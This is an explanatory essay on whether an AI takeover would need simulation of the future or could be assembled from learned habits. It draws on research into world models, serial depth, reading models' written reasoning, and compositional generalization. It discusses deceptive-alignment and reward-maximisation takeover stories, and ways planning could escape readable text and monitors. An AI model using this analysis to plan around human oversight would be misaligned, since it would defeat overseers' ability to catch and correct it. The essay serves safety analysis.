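# Whether unprecedented high-stakes plans require simulating the future or can be carried out from learned habits

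## What it means to simulate a plan or to act from habit

An agent, whether an animal, a person or a computer program, can choose an action in two broad ways. It can simulate the future, working out what an action would bring about and choosing on that basis, or it can act from habit, giving the response that training has attached to similar situations. The difference hardly matters for most daily business, because practice has already shown which responses work, but it matters a good deal for a plan that nobody has carried out before and that allows only one attempt. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue over one such plan, a takeover in which one or more AI systems gain control over human institutions and humans cannot reverse it. No such takeover has happened, so no system has learned from one. Would a system have to simulate the takeover in advance, or could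 it carry it out from learned habits?

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and then 246 metres along the rim of a Martian crater, on routes that Anthropic's AI model Claude had planned. These were the first AI-planned drives on another world, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so the operators couldn't steer the rover as it drove. They had to send a whole route and find out later how it went. Nobody could have towed the rover out if it got stuck. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

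Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave Claude images from orbit and what they had learned from years of driving rovers. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised it. The engineers ran the resulting commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables for hazards. They made few changes. At one narrow passage, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there.

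The digital twin certainly predicted the drive before it happened, and the engineers presumably did too. It is harder to say how much Claude itself predicted. Claude might have produced a good ten-metre segment by working out what the wheels would do on that sand, or by having learned how human drivers usually go round sand, and the finished route could look the same either way.

### Habits, world models and simulation

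A learned habit is a response that training has reinforced and that an agent produces directly from the present situation, without predicting outcomes when it acts. In machine learning, a policy is whatever turns a situation into an action, so a habit is a policy that works without prediction.

The forecasts come from a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an action the agent imagines taking, and predicts the state that would follow. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave this definition in an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In his slides for the lecture, *World Models* (2026), LeCun adds that such a model is causal, because it predicts the result of an intervention, and that it should leave out most of the detail. For example, a driver judging whether a car will fit through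 a gap doesn't need to picture the paintwork. LeCun also lists digital twins among the things a world model should *not* be.

Other researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learned representation that captures an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. LeCun's narrower sense is the useful one for a dispute about planning, since a representation can hold a great deal of knowledge and still not predict what a given action would do. Zhu gives the example of a program that learns to predict the next frame of ordinary video. Its predictions average over whatever the people in the footage happened to do, so it is of limited use to an agent choosing between actions.

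Counterfactual simulation means working out what would happen if an action were taken, before taking it, including in situations the agent has never met. The word "counterfactual" needs some care. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, reproduces a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Association asks what one observation indicates about another, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease. In symbols this is P(y|x), the probability of y given that one sees x.
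- Intervention asks what would follow from an act: if I take aspirin, will my headache go? Pearl writes P(y|do(x)), because making x happen can have different results from seeing it happen.
- Counterfactuals in the strict sense look back on what has already occurred and ask whether it would have gone otherwise. Was it the aspirin that stopped the headache?

A planner mostly needs the middle level. In "counterfactual simulation", "counterfactual" has its everyday sense of "contrary to fact", which also covers acts that nobody has performed yet.

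### Mode 1 and Mode 2

LeCun (2022) gave the two ways of acting plain names in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The paper proposes a machine that had not been built, but the distinction does not depend on the rest of the design.

In Mode 1, the agent perceives a state s and a policy module A returns an action, a = A(s). LeCun calls this process purely reactive, though he says the module can be sophisticated and can draw on short-term memory.

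In Mode 2, which takes longer, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, and its world model predicts each resulting state from the previous state and action: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). A cost module C scores how bad each predicted state is, and the scores sum to the sequence's total cost, F = ΣC(s[t]). The agent revises the sequence to lower this total, repeating the process until the total is low. It carries out only the first action or first few, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Control engineers have long used this method, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns the world model and part of the cost.

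The names Mode 1 and Mode 2 echo the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is fast and instinctive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Mode 2 is attractive because most of the mistakes happen in the model. Dawid and LeCun (2023) write in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that people imagine most outcomes instead of trying them all. A purely reactive learner has to find out by acting, which is slow and sometimes dangerous.

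### A blocked corridor

Suppose an agent has learned its way through a building. From a junction near the entrance, it can reach the goal in four steps by a short corridor or in eight by a longer passage. Then someone blocks the short corridor two steps in.

Take first an agent that runs on stored values. For each choice it keeps one number, the reward it has come to expect. If arriving pays 1 and every step before the last shrinks that by a tenth, the short corridor is worth 0.9³, about 0.73, and the long passage 0.9⁷, about 0.48. The agent learned these numbers by walking. After each move from a place s to the next place s′ it corrected the value V of the place it had just left:

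V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is any reward received on the move, γ is the discount of 0.9, and α sets how far a single experience shifts the value. Suppose we place the agent beside the barrier, where it tries to pass and fails, and then return it to the entrance. The value of the spot by the barrier has dropped, but the value at the junction hasn't changed, because the rule corrects only places the agent has just left. The agent still compares 0.73 with 0.48, so it walks back to the barrier. It will take the long passage only after enough failed trips have lowered the first value below the second.

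A planner instead stores a record of which step leads where. When it fails to get past the barrier, it deletes one link from that record. The first time it returns to the junction, it traces both routes through the updated record, finds that the short one no longer reaches the goal, and takes the long passage. It can do this without ever having walked the whole passage, as long as the record contains the pieces.

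Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated almost exactly this test, which derives from maze experiments with rats. They stress that the difference is qualitative, because an agent that works only from stored values fails the first trip after the change whatever its learning rate or other settings.

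The planner's advantage depends on its record being right. A planner that hasn't been shown the barrier walks into it like any other agent and does better only afterwards. In *Flexible navigation with neuromodulated cognitive maps*, simulated agents steered by an internal map, and the experimenters inserted a wall partway through. Collisions rose sharply, and the agents went back to exploring until they found another way round. In 9 of 64 runs, they did not find the goal again in time.

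Another agent merely reacts to each new view. It has no map or forecast, only responses such as turning back at a wall. It goes two steps into the blocked corridor, sees the barrier, comes two steps back out and takes the long passage, using twelve steps where the informed planner needed eight. It does need some memory, because the junction looks the same on the way out as on the way in, and an agent that responded only to the current view would keep turning back into the blocked corridor. With a memory of its last few moves, it gets through a building it has never encountered in this condition without predicting anything.

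This does little harm because the barrier is visible and a wasted walk takes only four steps. If the barrier were instead a patch of soft sand, like the kind that trapped Spirit, the reactive agent would be safe only if the sand looked like something it had learned to avoid. A planner would go around the sand if it were on its map. Otherwise it would get stuck too, unless its world model could predict from the look of an unfamiliar surface that the wheels would sink. Making that prediction is counterfactual simulation in the demanding sense, which takes much more than tracing routes on a map.

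### Between planning and habit

Real agents spread out between these extremes. Russek and colleagues examined an intermediate design that stores, for each place, a forecast of how much time the agent will go on to spend in every other place. If the reward moves, this agent picks the right route at once. If a passage closes it fails like the habit-bound one, because its forecasts still run through the barrier. (Rats and people taking detours in a maze behaved most like this design, according to *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, with some signs of full planning in the people.)

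Practice also turns planning into habit. LeCun supposes that an agent has a single world-model engine, which Mode 2 planning ties up because it can serve only one task at a time. In his proposal, the agent therefore plans, keeps the resulting action sequence, and trains the policy module to produce the same actions directly from the state. He calls the resulting skill "compiled". A planner that has taken the long passage fifty times can then turn left without tracing routes. A compiled habit can also give the planner a decent initial plan to improve on.

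An agent that acts from habit, without forecasting, may have learned that habit through extensive forecasting during training. Zhu describes a robot-control model, Fast-WAM, that learned to predict video frames and actions together, then acted without generating any frames. It performed competitively with systems that continued to predict while acting. But Zhu notes that a policy trained on simulated experience depends on the simulator's accuracy, particularly for sequences of events unlike those the simulator learned from.

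### Where language models fall

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers first train it on an enormous body of mostly human writing, adjusting the network to make the token that actually came next more probable. Then they fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, reports that gains in ability come increasingly from these later stages. A current model's training therefore includes its own trial and error as well as other people's text.

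A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model issues a command, software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model acts again. LeCun puts these agents in Mode 1. His slides describe them as mapping states to actions with "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and he told his audience at Brown that almost none of them can predict the results of their actions.

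But as Zhu points out, the log of an agent's work alternates between observations and actions. A single network that learns to continue such logs therefore learns both a policy (which action tends to follow an observation) and a world model in LeCun's own narrow sense (which observation tends to follow an action). *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) uses language models as world models. Given a state and a possible action, the model writes out the next state as text, and the agent consults that text before acting. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes training that changes an agent's policy from one that depends on the current state to one that also depends on a condensed forecast.

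In the corridor, such an agent might write that the barrier will stop it if it goes straight and that the left-hand passage leads around the barrier, before turning left. Although a reactive step produces each token, much as in Mode 1, the text as a whole serves the same function as Mode 2 if the forecast is right and the choice actually depends on it.

An agent can plan without foreseeing the consequences, or fail to make good use of accurate forecasts. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that sensibly opens a window to let out smoke but does not foresee that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill. The researchers then gave nine models a simulator they could consult before acting. In the games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts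 were correct. Some models consulted it in fewer than 1% of cases, agents misused about 15% of the forecasts, and on average most models did slightly worse at the agent tasks with the simulator than without it. The GPT-5 models did not show this drop. They were the newest models tested, and OpenAI has since replaced them, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

Zhu is cautious for the more general reason that a plausible continuation may not be an accurate forecast, and that ordinary training on text does not guarantee good predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over long periods.

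### "It has seen nothing like this"

Relying on learned habits is a concern in self-driving cars. LeCun wrote in 2022 that trained systems become reliable only after so many trials that even the rarest combinations of circumstances have come up often. A car may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly, while a person learning to drive can foresee the skid. Zhu describes how errors compound in a system that learned by imitation. Small errors lead it into situations that its examples barely cover, where it is more likely to err again.

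The same claim is reassuring when applied to an AI takeover. There is no record of a successful takeover to learn from, so we might expect a system that attempted one to flounder as the car does.

The worry and the comfort both depend on two assumptions, that the system has only habits and that the new situation differs from old ones in a way those habits cannot handle. The first is false for an agent with a good enough world model. The second is false for the reactive agent in the corridor, which had encountered walls before, though not the blocked building. The comfort would apply to a reactive agent like that one only if at least one essential step of a takeover were more like the sand than the barrier.

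## The skeptical case that a takeover would need simulation

Skeptics who take comfort from the missing precedent have to show that a takeover does contain such a step, and that no present system could foresee its way past it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. No AI takeover has happened, so training data contain no example of one.
2. A learned habit works only where the situation resembles those in which training formed it.
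3. So an AI system could carry out a takeover only by simulating it.
4. Present AI systems simulate unfamiliar situations badly or not at all.
5. So present AI systems cannot carry out a takeover.

No author defends all five arguments in this form, though LeCun comes closest. Others accept parts of the case, and some of them find it not at all reassuring.

Line 1 is a matter of fact, at least if an example has to be a real takeover by an AI. Line 4 is also a matter of fact, but someone has to check it again whenever developers release a better model.

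Line 2 looks factual, but whether it is depends on what "resembles" means. If it just means "is similar enough for the habit to work", the line is true by definition and we learn nothing about takeovers from it. To make it a factual claim, we need a measure of resemblance that we can apply before we know whether the habit succeeds, and the claim may then have exceptions. The reactive agent's situation in the blocked corridor, for example, was new if we compare buildings but familiar if we compare single steps.

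Line 3 is mostly conceptual. It follows from the first two lines only if habit and simulation are the only ways to succeed, which isn't quite true. The agent that ran on stored values did take the long passage after enough failed trips to the barrier. A defender of line 3 will answer that nobody could make fifty failed attempts at a takeover, because people would notice the first few and respond. That may well be right, but it is an empirical claim about how people would respond.

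The last step has a gap as well. A system that simulates badly might still simulate well enough.

### How strong is "only by simulating"?

Line 3 is false if "only" means that no conceivable system could take over without simulation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that any function can be carried out with a lookup table that lists the correct output for every possible input. A machine with such a table would act by looking up its input, without predicting anything, and with the right entries it would respond to every situation as well as the best strategist. But a table for n-bit inputs can need up to 2ⁿ rows, so a table for 300-bit inputs, which hold less than forty characters of text, would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. Somebody would also have to work out the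 correct output for each row.

A more sensible reading is that simulation is required in practice, meaning that no system people could build and train would succeed without it. The skeptic needs this version, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that gives it some support. The result concerns Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choice in which each action leads to new states with certain probabilities. Under widely believed but unproved conjectures, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve the general planning problem in this model. A shallow circuit performs few operations in sequence, however many it performs in parallel. So a good planner apparently has to work through many sequential steps, and extra parallel hardware can't replace them.

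But the result applies to the general problem as its size grows without limit, so it doesn't show that a takeover, or any other particular plan, is one of the hard cases. It also counts only the work done at the moment of choosing, and a habit may rely on a lot of work done earlier, in training.

The weakest reading is that simulation helps, in that agents with foresight succeed more often and lose less along the way. Hardly anyone would deny this. But line 5 would then mean only that present systems are less likely to succeed than systems with better foresight, and how much less likely would depend on what the takeover involved.

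### LeCun on agents that cannot predict

LeCun mainly argues for line 4. In the lecture that Brown University reported, he called acting without being able to predict the consequences "a very bad way to produce an action". He drew the conclusion about risk in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist who works on AI at Google DeepMind. The Decoder paraphrases him as saying that danger arises only if systems become autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan.

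One reason he gives is that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, whereas there are endless ways a street scene might continue. He also points out that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as developers use to train the largest language models, and has learned from it how objects fall and that they still exist when out of sight. Language models, he says, still struggle with basic physical tasks.

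If all of this is correct, it shows that language models are poor at predicting what happens to objects. But much of a takeover would involve software, institutions and people, which human writing describes at great length. LeCun's argument also requires that language models can't predict those, and his examples of dishwashers and dinner tables don't establish this. In the debate, Brown countered that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. This is evidence against the idea that they only repeat what they have seen, but solving a maths problem doesn't involve an opponent or require predicting what other people will do. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether language models contain world models.

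At Brown, LeCun added that acting without prediction "might be dangerous". This is compatible with "no existential threat" if the two remarks concern different harms. An agent with no foresight could hardly run a long campaign against people who resist it, but it could easily delete the wrong files or drive into a crowd. Anyone who relies on a lack of foresight to prevent a deliberate takeover therefore has to accept a higher risk of accidents.

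LeCun is also working to remove this safeguard. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build systems that can predict the results of their actions. He proposes to keep these systems safe by giving them fixed objectives and guardrails that block particular actions. If the company succeeds, line 4 will be false, and safety will depend on the guardrails.

### Roger's arithmetic

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger (2023) gave an earlier, quantitative version of the argument in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*. Part of his case is that training would not give a network a simple heuristic with the same effect as a complex plan to defeat humanity. He argued that the necessary actions are too specific to stumble on, and that no group of people has ever defeated the rest of humanity. Nor would training push a system gradually toward takeover, because the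 system would get no reward for following the first 1% of the plan. A system would therefore have to plan in order to take over.

This is a good argument against the possibility that training reinforces takeover itself. It is weaker if training rewards each of the necessary skills separately, in tasks unrelated to seizing power.

Where that planning could happen depends on how many steps a model can take in sequence. A language model produces each token by passing its text through a stack of layers. Each layer does many calculations at once but has to wait for the layer below, so the number of sequential steps is about the number of layers. Roger expected that networks built before 2030 would have fewer than 2,000 layers, since deeper ones would cost too much to train. He guessed that finding an effective plan to defeat humanity would take more than 2,000 steps, based partly on a comparison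 with people. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so a person who needs minutes to think of a complex deception takes more than 100,000 steps. On that scale, 2,000 steps is two seconds of thought. Roger acknowledged that the estimate was rough, writing that 2,000 "doesn't feel enough".

A model can get past this limit by writing, because each token it writes is fed back into the first layer and the next pass can build on it. The number of available steps then becomes the number of layers times the number of tokens. A network with 100 layers gets 100 steps from one token, 2,000 from 20 tokens, and the human schemer's 100,000 from 1,000 tokens. Most tokens do no useful work, as Roger noted. If only one in ten does, the model needs 200 tokens to reach the 2,000-step threshold and 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay, to reach the 100,000-step threshold.

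Roger concluded that language models would have to plan any takeover in writing, where people or other programs might catch them. He urged researchers to work on reading that text reliably and on stopping models from hiding information in it. He gave the whole set of hypotheses a probability of only about 20%, assuming that AI able to automate all cognitive tasks arrived before 2030. He also listed ways the hypotheses could fail, including that an AI radically better than people at hacking or manipulation might need only basic heuristics, not advanced planning. If that is right, simulation is not required even in practice, and line 3 fails.

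In 2023, Roger had seen no convincing example of a language model doing well on a task that takes an experienced person more than a minute of sequential thought. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length in writing before they answer, and Transformer describes current models as able to carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. Almost all the extra sequential steps have come from generating more tokens. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that the depth of a single pass has grown only slowly across open-weight models. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Roger's claim about single passes has therefore held up fairly well, but it gives line 4 little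 support, because an agent that writes isn't confined to a single pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since made the count more exact. They break a network into elementary operations on at most two numbers and look for the longest chain of them that runs between one piece of readable text and the next. They call its length the opaque serial depth. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, they calculate an upper bound of

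11,322 + 20 · log₂T

where T is the number of tokens the model is handling. At the model's maximum length the second term is 340 and the total 11,662. This doesn't contradict Roger's figure of 2,000, since one of his layers contains many of these operations. The formula also shows why a longer prompt can't substitute for written reasoning: doubling the text adds just 20 operations to the chain.

Whether the planning would have to appear in writing depends on the network's design. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text all at once and refines it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 23,571 if people can read the intermediate drafts, compared with 21,235 for a comparable ordinary model. If they can't, the depth is about 48 times larger in the worst case, and perhaps a third of that in normal use. Sheffield and colleagues warn that designs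 that feed a network's internal state back into it, instead of words, could greatly increase the depth. Such a model might still need to simulate a takeover, but people couldn't count on being able to read the simulation.

### Ability without a standing goal

Someone could accept that AI systems plan well and still doubt the usual takeover stories. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes this case against two well-known threat models, or specific accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first, deceptive alignment, a system behaves well during training as a means to a long-term goal its designers did not intend. In the second, reward maximisation, training a system to score highly leads it to pursue reward for its own sake and take control to secure more of it.

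The essay argues that both stories assume what it calls consequentialist planning. A system that plans this way has preferences about the state of the world that stay the same across tasks and extend beyond the current one, and it produces its outputs because it judges that they will best satisfy those preferences.

The essay readily grants the ability to plan. A rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever will walk six if someone moves the lever, and the author expects AI agents to get round obstacles in a similar way. An assistant that has to get its user to a meeting next Thursday may set reminders and choose a sensible hour. But its goal comes from the request. Given a research question in another session, it pursues the answer and has no interest in Thursday. The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

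- For every task, there is some outcome that the system pursues (∀ task ∃ outcome).
- There is some outcome that the system pursues in every task (∃ outcome ∀ task).

The author accepts the first statement and finds the published arguments for the second weak. The two takeover stories need the second.

This doesn't support line 4. It gives a separate reason to doubt a takeover, which is that a system able to plan one may have no lasting purpose that a takeover would serve. The argument seems to fit the cases it discusses well as an account of what training produces by default, but lasting goals can also come from elsewhere, including from people who supply them. In the comments, the author agreed that hostile developers who deliberately build such systems are a risk worth worrying about, and said that other dangers don't depend on the two stories. A takeover assembled from habits would be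 one of these dangers, since it would involve no consequentialist planning.

### Byrnes on a later kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of future AI, agrees with the skeptics about the limits of language models but is far more pessimistic than most of the skeptics' opponents. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) asks how an AI could find the actions needed to found a company or invent a science, since random actions won't do it. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field.) He thinks only two answers work in practice. One is imitative learning, in which a system learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. The other is consequentialism, in which a system has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them.

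Byrnes thinks language models owe nearly all their ability to imitation. In his view, this makes them fairly decent, because the people they imitate are, but it also keeps them from going far beyond what people have written. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans developed science and industry without textbooks to start from, but he thinks today's models would produce nothing comparable, because they have no sound way to decide which of their new ideas to keep, and their errors would accumulate.

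A reader objected that a perfect imitator of humans would also invent what humans invent. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate how the person changes during that month, at least not well enough to do the same for a subject missing from its training data.

Byrnes's division between imitation and consequentialism differs from the one between habit and simulation. His consequentialism includes both planning with a world model and reinforcement learning, which can produce habits. The agent with stored values never looked ahead in the corridor, but every number it used had been set by the results of past trips. A language model trained with enough reinforcement learning might therefore become dangerous in the way Byrnes fears without getting any better at simulation. How close present models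 are to this depends on how much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes says very little of it does. Transformer credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but agrees that most of what the models know comes from human text.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive in one of two ways. If language models keep getting their power from imitation, they will never reach superintelligence, and researchers will eventually build another kind of AI that does. Otherwise, someone will find a way to take language models far beyond human data, which he thinks would mean giving them the full power of consequentialism. He regards both outcomes as extremely dangerous with present safety techniques.

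He thinks the first is more likely. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the successor as "brain-like" AI, which would learn as the human brain does and might need only one gaming graphics card to train. He guesses that once such a system did anything impressive, zero to thirty person-years of further work would turn it into a superintelligence. He doesn't argue there for his claim that language models will fall short, and he says he could be wrong about it. If he is right, line 5 is true of today's systems but is almost no evidence about the next kind. He expects that kind to arrive with very little warning, probably in 5 to 25 years.

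## The reply that new plans can be built from known steps

Even if Roger is right that training would never reinforce a takeover, it might reinforce the separate skills a takeover requires, and an agent might later combine them. A plan can be new even if every step in it is familiar. Claude's route along the crater rim was probably like this. No rover had driven it, but each ten-metre segment may have looked much like segments that human drivers had already planned.

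If new plans can be built from known steps, we learn little about how hard a plan is from the fact that nobody has ever done it. An agent that knows 50 kinds of step can arrange them into about 10³⁴ sequences of 20, so almost every long plan it could carry out is untried. This reply accepts the second line of the skeptic's argument, that a habit works only in situations like those it was learned in. But an agent faces only one step at a time, so perhaps only the steps have to be familiar.

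The same number is also a weakness in the reply, because nearly all of those sequences are useless and something has to pick out one that works. The skeptic will say that picking it out takes simulation. We first need to ask the more basic question of whether language models can combine familiar parts in new ways at all. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization and have tested it on many small, harmless tasks.

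### Making every step look familiar

Most language-model agents keep a log of everything they have done and read all of it before each new command. As the log grows, it looks less like anything from training, even when the next step is simple. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested a way to avoid this by changing the harness, the software that decides what text each call to the model contains. They argue that a good harness can split a new task so that every call resembles the model's training data. They call such a task "locally in-distribution".

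Their preferred harness keeps a long input outside the model, in a programming environment. A root model looks at a small sample and writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model with a short question, and combines the answers. Suppose the job is to count the spam in 10,000 messages. The root model can write much the same program as it would for 500 messages, and each fresh copy labels only a handful. The whole job is far bigger than anything in training, but each model call involves only a familiar kind of task.

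The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on short versions of six tasks. They tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer and on three tasks from other domains. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same short tasks without a harness. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each cell shows the scores before and after training.

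| Test | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden items, up to 64 times longer | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| Following links in a network, 2 to 8 times longer | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| Questions about documents, 8 times longer | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| Labelling and counting short texts, 8 times longer | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| Finding pairs of records, 4 times longer | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
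| Picking the best answer from a list, 16 times longer | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.46 |
| New domain: labelling spam | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.56 |
| New domain: finding related maths problems | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.12 → 0.30 |
| New domain: finding errors in chatbot transcripts | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.07 → 0.19 |

Before training, the model usually scored about as well without the harness as with it. Training taught the model how to divide the work, and this skill carried over to much longer inputs and, less strongly, to new subjects. The ability to call fresh copies of itself also mattered. When the model could write code but not call copies, training raised its score for following links, which a short program can do, from 0.14 to 0.84, but lowered its score for labelling texts from 0.14 to zero.

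The term "locally in-distribution" is ambiguous, though. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues say they call a prompt "in-distribution" if the model can reasonably respond to it, whether or not training included it. If a familiar step is just one the model can do, then models will unsurprisingly succeed at familiar steps. The skeptic's second line has the same problem with the word "resembles".

The researchers also used a measure that doesn't depend on success, counting how many tokens the root model's work on a long task shared with its successful work in training. The overlap was much higher for harnesses that kept the input outside the model, which supports their account. But high overlap didn't guarantee success. With a harness modelled on ordinary coding agents, the model reused methods that had worked on short inputs, such as reading a fixed part of the file or writing out long lists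 by hand, and these failed on long ones.

The model's training also helped much less when new tasks had to be divided differently. On eight harder benchmarks of this kind, the same training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average from 15.3% to 22.3%, and a stronger 27-billion-parameter model's only from 46.1% to 48.5%. The researchers got the 27-billion-parameter model to 58.5% by instead giving Claude Opus 5.5 examples of each kind of task and having it work out a suitable division. Claude then built practice tasks with different content that called for the same division, and the 27-billion-parameter model trained on those. It learned to carry out these plans well, but Claude, a more capable model, had come up with them.

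### Why separate practice is often not enough

Most plans are harder than counting spam because their steps depend on one another. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, draw these relations as a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the first one's result. They distinguish three kinds of graph, in order of difficulty:

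- A single-skill chain repeats one skill, such as inserting one number after another into a list. The model has to stay correct for many steps in a row.
- A multi-skill chain mixes skills. Take the list [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, then insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the result is [2, 5, 4, 3]. A slip anywhere spoils everything after it.
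- A branch-merge graph splits into separate lines of work whose results have to fit together later. A builder who has the windows made while the walls go up is in this position on the day the windows arrive.

He and colleagues trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter model on single operations and another on whole sequences, for the same number of training steps. They trained on small problems and tested on larger ones. Training on single operations made the model better at those operations but barely helped with single-skill chains, and helped even less with mixed chains. On branch-merge problems, this model's accuracy soon fell to near zero as the problems grew, although it still did the single operations almost perfectly. The copy trained on sequences did much better on them and was about as good at single operations. The researchers saw the same difference in two other small models,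 and in a pilot study where the model had to call software tools.

One reason is that errors compound. The other is that a sequence leads the model into situations that separate practice rarely covers. He and colleagues express both in one formula:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the average error rate on single steps in training. For each kind of situation, consider the ratio of the number of times it is expected to come up in the plan to its share of the training examples. C is the largest of these ratios. If training covers the situations in the same proportions as the plan, C equals the number of steps. A 20-step plan with an average error rate of 0.1% then fails at most 2% of the time.

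If one kind of situation comes up twice in the plan but made up only 1% of training, C is at least 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200, so the plan could fail 20% of the time. All of the model's errors might fall in that 1%. It would then get the situation wrong one time in ten while its average error rate was only 0.1%, and the plan would run into the situation twice. Training on separate skills may include no examples of the points where branches merge. The formula then gives no guarantee, even for a model that never makes a mistake on single steps.

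This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the reply. An agent might have learned every step of a takeover in unrelated jobs and still be bad at getting from one step to the next. But this only helps the skeptic if the agent has practised the steps in isolation. Zhang and colleagues note that developers commonly train agents on difficult coding tasks from start to finish, so today's agents get a lot of practice at moving between steps. The question is whether practice at some combinations of steps prepares a model for others.

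### Results that seem to conflict

Several groups have tested this with small models, and at first sight their results disagree. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of maths skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. For example, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a follow-up led by the same researcher, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a model write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Each training problem had one complication, such as gravity or a moving box, and the test problems combined two.

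Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, did train a model on combinations. They linked pairs of maths problems so that the answer to the first supplied a number in the second, then tested the model on chains of three. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, focused more on how a model chooses a method. They used arithmetic problems with scrambled symbols, which a model could solve by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result.

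| Study | Model size (parameters) | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, *OMEGA* | 7 billion | Two maths skills learned apart | Little or no gain for most pairs; +7.5 and +15 points for the best |
| Sun and colleagues, *OMEGA* | 7 billion | Problems that defeat the usual method | Often 0% after training |
| Sun and colleagues, *RL Grokking Recipe* | 4 billion | Two complications learned apart | Near 0% before training, 60–70% after |
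| Sun and colleagues, *RL Grokking Recipe* | 4 billion | Motion of a new kind | Near 0% before and after |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 to 30 billion | Chains of three problems | 40% without practice on pairs and 69% with it (smallest model); 58% and 78% (largest) |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Harder problems of two types | 95% or more with two methods to choose from; 50–60% with one |

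*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by Yuan and colleagues (2026) also reports a positive result. According to Xu and colleagues, it found that training on combinations of text operations can give a model new reasoning skills, though only in an artificial setting.

Differences in how the parts fit together explain much of the disagreement. The bouncing-ball study's own explanation is that its programs combine "structurally". A program can have one piece of code for gravity and another for the moving box, and whoever writes it only has to include both. The maths problems in *OMEGA* required the model to work out how to apply one skill to the material of the other, which is more like having an idea.

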